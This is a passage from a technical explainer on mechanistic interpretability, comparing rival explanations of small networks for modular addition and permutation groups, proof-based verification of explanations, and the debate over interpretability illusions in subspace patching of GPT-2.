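| 44 | 165° | 1 | 0.13 |
| 17 | 43° | 1 | 0.93 |

On the frequency-3 circle alone, the Pizza gives 11 a score of 0.0266 and both 31 and 50 a score of 0.0265, so even a tiny imprecision in the network would determine which scores highest. When the three circles are added in equal proportions, 11 scores 1.09, while 31 and 50 score only 0.22. The next-highest scores are 0.93, for 4 and 18. A network that uses the Pizza can therefore answer every question correctly, even though each of its circles fails on some pairs.

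### Evidence that fits both algorithms

Both algorithms use circular embeddings and give correct answers. Both also fit the finding that a network depends on a few frequencies and can do without the rest, because each algorithm works on one circle at a time and adds up the results. Ablating a frequency shows that the network uses the corresponding circle, but not how it combines the two points on it.

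A formula can fit the logits well and still be the wrong one. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the other formula could explain 81% of their variance. Algebra gives about the same figure, since the formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)) and their squared correlation over all inputs is close to 8/π², or 0.81. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula on a network that used only the Pizza algorithm might mistake the remaining 19% for noise.

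Nanda and colleagues' main network meets this stricter standard. In a pure Pizza, the Clock formula could explain at most 81% of the variance in the logits, but it explained 95% in this network. The same ceiling applies to the match between the neurons' outputs and the sine and cosine of the sum, which was at least 93% here. The network with the 64% fit is harder to classify from its logits, because either algorithm could leave that much variance unexplained if other computations added to the output. However, its neurons' outputs matched the sine and cosine of the sum at 94% on average, which favours the Clock.

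### Measurements that separate them

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. One, gradient symmetricity, tests whether the network treats its two inputs alike. For a given logit, they calculated the gradient with respect to the embedding of a, which is a vector describing how the logit would respond to small changes in that embedding, and did the same for b. They took the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, and averaged it over 100 random combinations of a, b and c.

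The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the similarity is 1. In the Clock, the effect of moving a's point depends on where b's point is. Differentiating the Clock's formula for one circle gives a similarity of cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

Model A's score rules out the Clock, but it is only weak evidence for the Pizza, because an attention layer that can only add almost always produces nearly symmetric gradients, whatever the later layers do. Model B's score rules out a pure Pizza, but it is also well above the zero expected from a pure Clock.

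The other measurement, distance irrelevance, concerns the outputs. Zhong and colleagues grouped the pairs by their difference, a − b, and calculated the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit within each group. They then divided the average of these figures by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a pure Pizza model, every pair in a group has the same correct logit, so the result is 0. If the difference doesn't affect the logit, the result is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

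This is better evidence that Model A uses the Pizza, because its attention layer does not determine the result. A high score is less informative. The correct logit never varies in a pure Clock, so there is nothing to measure, and Model B's 0.85 describes its departures from the formula. Its correct logits varied with a + b, which the Clock does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this happens because the last step, in which the network scores the candidate answers, is imprecise. Random noise in the logits would also produce a score near 1, so a high score can rule out the Pizza without confirming the Clock.

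Sager and colleagues trained simple networks without attention, most of them to add modulo 31. Their distance irrelevance was above 0.97, but in some of them the Clock formula explained as little as 42% of the variance in the logits. The researchers therefore ran a more direct test, adding the Pizza's terms to the fitted formula. These terms would have explained another 19% of the variance in a pure Pizza, but they explained at most another 0.12% in the networks tested this way. That is strong evidence against the Pizza, though both formulas leave a large part of these networks' output unexplained.

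### Circle isolation

The clearest contrast between Models A and B came from an ablation that Zhong and colleagues call circle isolation. They found the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. These came in pairs, each containing one circle. The researchers then kept a single pair and removed the rest of the embedding. The two algorithms would be expected to make different errors after this change.

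Model A answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle left. Its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. This difference does not show in the intact models, because their other circles correct the errors. Researchers had to disable the redundant parts to see how one part works by itself, as they did with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

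Isolating the circles also allowed a cleaner comparison of the formulas. On each of Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all 205,379 logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Without an alternative for comparison, 75% would look like a respectable fit. The Pizza formula also predicts which questions the isolated circle gets wrong.

Restoring all three circles recovered most of Model A's accuracy. The paper gives the figure as 91.4% in the main text and 99.7% in a footnote, without explaining the difference. Model B reached 100% with its first three circles.

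Model A also had three fainter circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle almost coincide on its partner. On the frequency-3 circle, 40 and 30 are 177° apart, but at frequency 6 they are only 6° apart. The partner circles could therefore handle exactly the pairs on which the main circles fail. By the end of training they contributed little: alone they gave 16.7% accuracy, and removing them from Model A lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. In a similar network that the researchers examined early in training, removing one such circle lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The researchers conjecture that the partner circles form early to compensate for the Pizza's weakness, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

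### Turning up the attention

Models A and B are the two ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues built networks in between by mixing ordinary attention weights, M, with a matrix of ones, J:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

The attention rate α is 0 in Model A and 1 in Model B. "The Clock and the Pizza" describes training many one-layer networks of width 128 (the length of the embedding vectors) with randomly chosen attention rates, and then another set with widths from 32 to 512.

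Most networks with circular embeddings had the symmetric gradients and low distance irrelevance of the Pizza at low attention rates, and looked like Clocks at high rates. The change was fairly sharp and happened at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is. This fits the trend, but they did not test it separately.

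The paper's cut-offs for classifying networks are somewhat arbitrary. Its text says typical Pizzas score below 0.4 on distance irrelevance and typical Clocks score above 0.4, but the researchers drew the boundary at 0.6. Some intermediate networks may be mixtures, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

The comparison also leaves out most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had embeddings circular enough to include, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the paper does not explain how those networks add.

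Attention makes the Clock more likely but does not guarantee it. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that behaved as a Pizza on both measurements (distance irrelevance 0.156, gradient symmetricity 0.995). They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training a network with ordinary attention, but it faded as training continued. Removing attention does not always produce a Pizza either. When they placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, simple networks without attention generally had very high distance irrelevance. Sager and colleagues' networks, which also keep the two inputs separate, fit that pattern.

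### A disagreement about different networks

In 2023, the Clock and the Pizza were proposed as explanations of different trained networks, not as competing explanations of one set of weights. Nanda and colleagues had described networks with ordinary attention, and Zhong and colleagues agreed that such networks can use the Clock. But they claimed that networks with a different architecture, or sometimes the same architecture trained again, can solve the task by another method, the Pizza. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later argued that both kinds of network use one mechanism. If the 2023 classification is right, it refutes only the generalisation that networks trained with weight decay consistently learn the Clock. The most direct counterexamples are networks with ordinary attention that use the Pizza.

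The two accounts conflict as explanations of Model A. A researcher who knew the Clock algorithm and looked only at Model A's embeddings would have found the expected circles and had good reason to report that Model A also used the Clock. Ablating the circles would have lowered accuracy, which would have seemed to confirm the report.

That researcher would then have looked for a step in Model A that multiplies the two inputs, but its attention layer cannot do this. They would also have expected each circle to work equally well for every value of a − b. If Model A used the Clock, its frequency-3 circle would give the correct answer to 40 + 30 a full score, but the actual score is close to zero.

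## Two explanations of the same kind of permutation network, 2023–2024

Most of the networks that used the Clock had a different attention layer from those that used the Pizza. Two later papers disagreed more directly, about networks that shared one architecture and training recipe and learned to combine permutations (reorderings) of five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except where the matrices are single numbers. They proposed that the neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets.

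### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The integers modulo p under addition are one example. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. The product ab means b first, then a. The order matters. If P swaps the first two objects in a row and Q moves the last one to the front, then P followed by Q turns ABCDE into EBACD, but Q followed by P turns it into AEBCD.

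The 24 permutations that leave E in last place form a subgroup (a smaller group inside S₅), because combining any two of them still leaves E last. The other 96 permutations fall into four more classes of 24, according to whether E ends up first, second, third or fourth. These five classes are the cosets of the subgroup. Sorting permutations by which object they move to first place gives another family of five cosets.

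A matrix representation, written ρ, assigns a square matrix to each permutation so that the product of two permutations' matrices is the matrix of the combined permutation. The sign representation assigns the 1 × 1 matrix 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. Permutation matrices carry more information. They have a 1 in row i, column j if the object in place j moves to place i, and zeros elsewhere. For three objects, the matrix that swaps the first two has the rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0) and (0 0 1). The 5 × 5 permutation matrices for S₅ all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation. This is one of the seven irreducible representations of S₅, which are those that do not split into smaller representations.

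### The matrix account

The network has a separate embedding for each of the two permutations, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 120 output logits. Chughtai and colleagues trained it on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and proposed that it works in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c a logit equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

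For the correct answer, the matrix in step 3 is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes the Clock.

In the network the researchers studied most closely, the sign and standard representations accounted for nearly all the variance in the embeddings and 94% of the variance in the output weights. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The researchers could also recover the standard matrix ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons' outputs.

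Their ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing the standard ρ(ab) component from the neurons' outputs raised the loss (the penalty that training minimises) from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of 4.79 for a network that gives every answer equal probability. Removing the components for ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not change the loss, and replacing the ρ(ab) component with the exact matrix entries lowered it by 70%.

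Step 2 had the least support, because ReLU neurons cannot multiply their inputs directly. Four neurons can multiply two signs s and t, since |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st. Chughtai and colleagues found neurons of this kind for the sign representation. They expected the 4 × 4 matrices to work similarly but did not show how. They also noticed that the embeddings seemed to cluster into cosets of a 12-element subgroup, but were unsure whether this was meaningful.

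### The coset account

Stander and colleagues made such clusters the centre of their explanation. In their main example, a neuron tests whether the product ab moves E from last place to first. It receives one number from each permutation:

| Place k | Input from a, if a moves the object in place k to first place | Input from b, if b moves E to place k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
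| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If b moves E to second place and a moves the object in second place to first, the inputs are −2 and 2, which sum to zero. The sum is zero exactly when E ends up first. Otherwise it is positive or negative. The ReLU neuron responds only to positive sums, and a partner neuron with both signs reversed responds to the negative ones.

When one of these neurons fires, it lowers the logits of all permutations that put E first, relative to the others. The 25 combinations of an object and a place together identify the permutation, because only the right answer receives no penalty. Networks can build the same kind of circuit from other subgroups.

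To look for such neurons, the researchers trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. For each neuron, they looked for the subgroup whose cosets best accounted for its inputs, checking every subgroup. By their measure, more than 99.2% of the neurons fitted some subgroup, and in most of these the inputs were almost perfectly constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, though this was a mild test because there were so few of them.

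Stander and colleagues copied the training recipe but did not examine the weights that Chughtai and colleagues had trained. Different weights could in principle explain the disagreement, but both teams made general claims. Chughtai and colleagues reported their algorithm in every network they studied, across seven groups and two architectures. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks on S₅ and found both patterns in all of them, with each neuron's weights belonging to a single irreducible representation and also constant on cosets. The two teams' observations were therefore compatible, but they disagreed about the algorithm behind them.

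### Why the evidence for matrices also fits cosets

The example neuron shows why the same measurements could support either account. Its input from b depends only on where b moves E, which is given by the last column of b's permutation matrix. The input is a weighted sum of that column's entries, with weights −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Because the weights add up to zero, the direction that all permutation matrices leave unchanged contributes nothing, and the input lies entirely in the standard representation. A network made of such neurons would have the embeddings that Chughtai and colleagues observed, without multiplying them as matrices.

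The logits fit both explanations for a similar reason. In the standard representation, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is one less than the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place. The number of such objects is also the number of object-and-place cosets, out of 25, that contain both ab and c. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces logits that follow the trace. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between coset counts and traces.

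Even the neurons' outputs match. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the variance in their standard neurons came from each matrix. Averaging the example neuron's output over all pairs of permutations gives nearly the same split:

| Component | Measured in the network | Calculated for the example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(a) | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| ρ(b) | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| ρ(ab) | 11.3% | 11.8% |
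| None of these | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The ablations cannot distinguish between the two explanations either. In the example neuron, the ρ(ab) component carries the information about whether E ends up first, so removing it would damage a coset circuit just as much.

### The absolute-value test

Stander and colleagues listed several findings that the matrix account did not predict, starting with the cosets themselves. Neurons that tested for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. Neurons that tested for different cosets of closely related subgroups had an average correlation of about zero, even though they often belong to the same irreducible representation.

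They also ran interventions and used one as evidence against the matrix account. They replaced each neuron's ReLU function with the absolute value. If the network only needs to detect whether two inputs cancel, this should lower the loss, because each neuron would then respond to negative sums as well as positive ones. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account did not predict this, but it did not rule it out either, because it left the multiplication step unspecified.

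To test whether these interventions could identify a coset circuit, Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot use the coset algorithm.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
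| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both sets of networks. In the addition networks, taking the absolute value again reduced the loss, from 0.071 to 0.0045. The coset account had passed tests it could have failed, but a network with a different algorithm also passed them.

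### The structure both accounts missed

Neither account explained how the neurons work together. In the coset account, each neuron could have its own five numbers instead of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A wrong answer might then receive no penalty from any neuron, because a single ReLU neuron misses half of the cases in which its inputs don't cancel.

Wu and colleagues found that in many networks the numbers have a common source. In the standard representation, the five places correspond to five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, which form the corners of a four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. Each permutation's matrix rearranges these vectors among themselves, and the researchers call a set with this property a ρ-set. Projecting the five vectors onto a single direction gives five numbers, v₁ to v₅, and all the neurons in the circuit use the same direction.

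For inputs a and b, let π = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which moves nothing exactly when c is the right answer. Apart from scaling and a constant shared by all candidates, the formula that Wu and colleagues give for the circuit then reduces to

logit of c = −[ReLU(v_π(1) − v₁) + … + ReLU(v_π(5) − v₅)]

where π(k) is the place to which π moves the object in place k. The right answer scores 0. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a candidate for which π swaps two neighbouring places scores −2, and one for which it swaps the first and last scores −8. The five differences always add up to zero, so if π moves anything, at least one difference is positive and the candidate loses points. Shared numbers therefore guarantee what separate coset neurons did not.

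The formula also explains the result of the absolute-value test. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2 and the x terms cancel in the sum, replacing ReLU with |x| doubles the logits. Because the network is already accurate, this raises the probability it assigns to correct answers and lowers its loss.

A single neuron's inputs have this structure exactly when they have both of the earlier patterns. The structure also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation much more often than another 4 × 4 representation, the standard one multiplied by the sign. Chughtai and colleagues had left that question open. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors. The smallest for the other representation has 10 vectors and needs 100 of the layer's 128 neurons.

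Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation, when most subgroups' cosets involve several. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved that training leads to this result with probability one in a similar network, where neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU and training covers every pair.

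### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation without interventions by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had developed this method on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. For these transformers, checking all 16.8 million inputs proves the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A proof that used the transformers' structure took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. Gross and colleagues compare such a proof to an ablation that sets everything unexplained to the most harmful values possible.

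For permutations, the proof takes four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its correct logit beats the best wrong one.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones, in the direction that would reduce this margin.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds that limit.

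The real network is guaranteed to answer every pair counted in step 4 correctly. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can never raise it above the true accuracy. Step 2 also takes very little compute with the ρ-set explanation, because the logits depend only on π. The margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so running the idealised network once is enough.

All 100 networks had an accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The average guarantee over all 100 was only 50.4%, because the results fell into two groups, one near 100% and the other at 0%.

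Inspection showed that 45 networks did not fit the explanation. Some had neurons that did not share a direction, and others lacked some of the required pairs of vectors. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. The explanation covered fewer networks for some other groups. On A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% of the networks did not fit it.

The proof based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. The account does not specify a neuron's inputs or output weights, so the proof had to assume worst-case values, and the possible error exceeded the margin. Wu and colleagues did not report a separate proof for the matrix account, which leaves the ReLU step as a black box. They say they could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

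### What a proof adds to an intervention

An intervention tests one predicted change, and a network running a different algorithm may respond the same way, as the addition networks did. A proof must cover the whole computation, so anything the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee. The proof's length also indicates how much the explanation simplifies the network. Checking every pair gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding, so a strong guarantee is informative only if the proof is shorter than that check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of a mechanistic explanation.

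A failed proof is much harder to interpret. The neurons were constant on cosets, yet the proof based on the coset account guaranteed zero accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned the account into a proof, since there is no formal rule for doing so. The failure therefore shows that their version of the coset account was too incomplete to guarantee any accuracy, but not that the account was false.

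A guarantee of accuracy also does not cover everything a network does. The same approach gave no meaningful limit on the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its answers. Larger networks present another difficulty, which Gross and colleagues identified in their transformers. Small unexplained errors in successive components can combine in many ways, and a proof that allows for the worst combination may guarantee nothing, even when the errors are harmless in practice.

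## The dispute over subspace patching, 2023–2026

Proofs like these need an explanation of the whole computation. Researchers rarely have one for a language model, so they mainly test explanations by intervening on the model. Since 2023 they have often patched a single direction inside a component instead of the whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can change a model's answer just as a hypothesis predicts even though the model does not use that direction. They called this an interpretability illusion. Two months later, Stanford researchers who had developed the main method for finding directions rejected the label. The two sides largely agree about the algebra and about what GPT-2 small does, but disagree about what a successful patch is evidence for.

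### How researchers search for a direction

A component's activation usually carries several pieces of information at once. For example, on the Mary prompt, the residual stream at "to" encodes whether the name to avoid came first or second. Patching along a single direction is meant to change only one of these pieces.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by optimisation. The researcher starts with a proposed algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as the position of the repeated name. For each pair of prompts, the algorithm predicts what the network should answer if that variable took its value from the other prompt. DAS patches along a trial direction and adjusts that direction by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the general version that Grant and colleagues describe, DAS learns a matrix that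 re-expresses the whole activation in new coordinates, then swaps a block of those coordinates. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted answer.

A direction scores well in this procedure if patching along it has the intended effect, for whatever reason. The procedure does not examine how the network reaches its answer on ordinary prompts.

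### A direction that is half disconnected and half dormant

A patch along a direction v can only work if the two prompts differ along v, so that there is something to copy, and a change along v can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that v can get one property from each of two unrelated directions.

Let d be a disconnected direction, which varies between the prompts but which no later component reads. Let m be a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Both have length one and they are at right angles. The mixture is

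v = (d + m)/√2

Suppose the saved activation s and the original activation h differ by 4 along d and by 0 along m. Then

(s − h)·v = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83

and the patch adds 2.83v = 2d + 2m to the original activation. The movement along d does nothing. The movement of 2 along m can change the answer, although m does not move when the network processes either prompt. Patching along d alone would have had no effect, and neither would patching along m alone. An equal mixture is also the most effective one. If v lies at an angle φ from d, the patch moves m by 4·cos φ·sin φ, which is largest at 45°, so an optimiser that rewards the size of the effect will tend towards it.

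Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Patched part | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
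| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The halfway direction does as well as h₃, without touching the value that carries the signal.

### Name position in GPT-2 small

In a transformer, this can easily happen in the MLP layers. Each layer's output matrix in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neuron outputs to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those outputs have no effect on the residual stream. These dimensions form the matrix's nullspace, and every direction in it is disconnected.

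Makelov and colleagues expect an illusory direction in most MLP layers that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream. The layer reads the stream, so its neurons vary with the information the stream carries, and some of that variation falls in the nullspace of the layer's output matrix. That matrix can also write in any direction of the stream, so some pattern of neuron outputs must write to the direction that later components read. Both can be true even if the layer does nothing with the information.

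Makelov and colleagues tested this on the IOI task with pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary". But if the position signal from one prompt replaces the signal in the other, the name movers should avoid "Mary" instead of "John", and the model should answer "John". The S-inhibition heads write this signal in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers read it in layers 9 and 10. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the neurons of MLP layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

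Their main measure was the percentage drop in the logit difference. At 100%, the two names' logits are equal on average, and above 100%, the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP layer 8, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
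| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying everything in the MLP layer made the model slightly more confident of the right name, yet copying one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers dropped the disconnected part of the direction, which later components cannot read. As predicted, the direction was split almost equally between the disconnected part, with length 0.65, and the rest, with length 0.75. An equal split would give 0.71 each. The two name orders were much easier to tell apart along the disconnected part. The test prompts used different names, objects and templates from the training prompts, so DAS had not simply memorised its training data. Subspaces of 100 directions showed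 the same pattern.

The residual-stream direction behaved differently, and Makelov and colleagues argue that the model really uses it. Their evidence goes beyond the patch itself:

- The name movers' queries read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the direction has 91% of its length there, compared with about half for a random direction.
- It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Two random directions would typically have about 0.03.
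- The S-inhibition heads write to it.

The location also helps because everything that earlier layers contribute at "to" passes through the stream at this point. No signal can bypass the patch, whereas one can easily bypass an MLP layer. One weakness is that every direction in the stream is connected to at least one later component, so the last row of the table removes only what the three name movers do not read.

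### Uninvolved, or cancelling out

These results leave two rival accounts of MLP layer 8 open. One is that the layer plays no part in passing on the position. The other, which Makelov and colleagues raise themselves, is that the layer contains two directions that both carry the position but have opposite effects.

In the example with d and m, a researcher can describe the layer as having one disconnected direction and one dormant direction, or as having two active directions that cancel. Patching along (d + m)/√2 adds 2d + 2m, and patching along (d − m)/√2 adds 2d − 2m, which has the opposite effect on the output. Patching along both adds 4d, which has no effect. These results fit both descriptions, and no patch within the layer can distinguish between them.

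Makelov and colleagues prefer the first account. They argue that pairs of strong signals that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common, and that the second account would have to apply to nearly every MLP layer along the path. They also replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their best evidence, because a layer with random weights has learned nothing about names. It shows that a successful patch is not evidence that the trained layer is involved, though it does not prove that the layer is uninvolved.

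### Editing facts

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. For a pair of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model answer "Rome" to the first. These patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching all the neurons in the layer had a negligible effect.

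They then linked these patches to ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one layer's output matrix W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. (This is a rank-1 edit, since the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.) If x is the vector of neuron outputs, the edit and the patch make similar additions to the layer's output:

- The edit adds (b·x)a.
- The patch adds ((s − x)·v)Wv.

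A ROME edit and a patch along one direction both add a fixed vector, scaled by a number that depends on the input. For each ROME edit, Makelov and colleagues calculated a closely related intervention on one direction, and in layers 20 to 35 the two had very similar effects. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the rewrite score, which is 1 when the model is certain of the new answer, fell below 0.001 in every case. They could also turn each successful patch into a rank-1 edit that changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way.

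This would explain a puzzling earlier finding, that ROME can edit a fact in layers where other methods find no trace of it. The edit may create a new route through the layer. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stored the fact, though this is not a flaw in a method meant to change the model.

### The Stanford reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied permutation networks) objected to both the definition and the experiments. They regard the directions as discoveries about how networks represent information, not as illusions.

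Wu and colleagues' main argument uses the copying network. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing its disconnected part and checking whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues applied this test to h₃, the direction everyone accepts. The output depends on 2h₂ + h₃, so lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 has no effect. The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect, so by this standard h₃ is an illusion too.

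The calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the apparent illusion worse. Working through the patch gives the opposite result. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patched hidden values are (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so the patch keeps its full effect. But in the copying network, the test cannot single out h₃ with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the halfway direction also passes, because the network has only one output and every direction that affects it has the same rescaled connected part. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃.

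The objection is weaker for GPT-2 small. After rescaling, the test measures whether the part of the direction that can affect later components varies between prompts. In MLP layer 8 it hardly varied, and less than a third of the effect remained, compared with about nine-tenths in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction the network uses will usually have some disconnected part, because nothing keeps natural variation between inputs out of the nullspace. The size of the loss therefore matters, since a disconnected part alone proves nothing.

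They also argue that the copying network has more than one correct description. In rotated coordinates it computes x − x + x. The first term carries the input along the supposedly illusory direction, the second cancels it and the third carries it again. Replacing only the first x gives the patched result. Makelov and colleagues make the same point in their own paper, but reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream. They consider this a poor way to describe the model because heads and MLP layers do such different jobs. Their preference is reasonable, but it rests on what researchers have found in other circuits, not on the algebra.

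#### Objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues read an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as "a failure to find any relevant structure". DAS directions often score around 85% in their own work, so they would have rejected the MLP direction immediately. They also object to measuring the fall in the logit difference, because it can halve when nothing of interest has changed, as when a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025.

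That example does not describe the IOI experiment, where the model starts with a logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in that difference leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also note that several heads and layers usually share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' rerun of the experiment supports this. Each head in layer 8 had an interchange accuracy of about 0% on its own, including heads 8.6 and 8.10, which both teams believe carry the position. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction across all the heads but one, accuracy fell most when they left out either of these two. A low interchange accuracy therefore does not show that a component is uninvolved.

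The rerun reproduced the original's main findings. The best direction in the residual stream reached about 70% and the MLP direction about 4%, and the information seemed to enter the stream mostly through the attention heads of layer 8. Neither team thinks MLP layer 8 passes on the position.

The criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force the answer "Rome", and would probably fail on other pairs of landmarks. Wu and colleagues would train on many pairs and test on new ones. Their criticism weakens the claim that the illusion threatens DAS as careful researchers use it. It does not affect the IOI result, which used new names and templates, or the comparison with ROME, which also works on one fact at a time.

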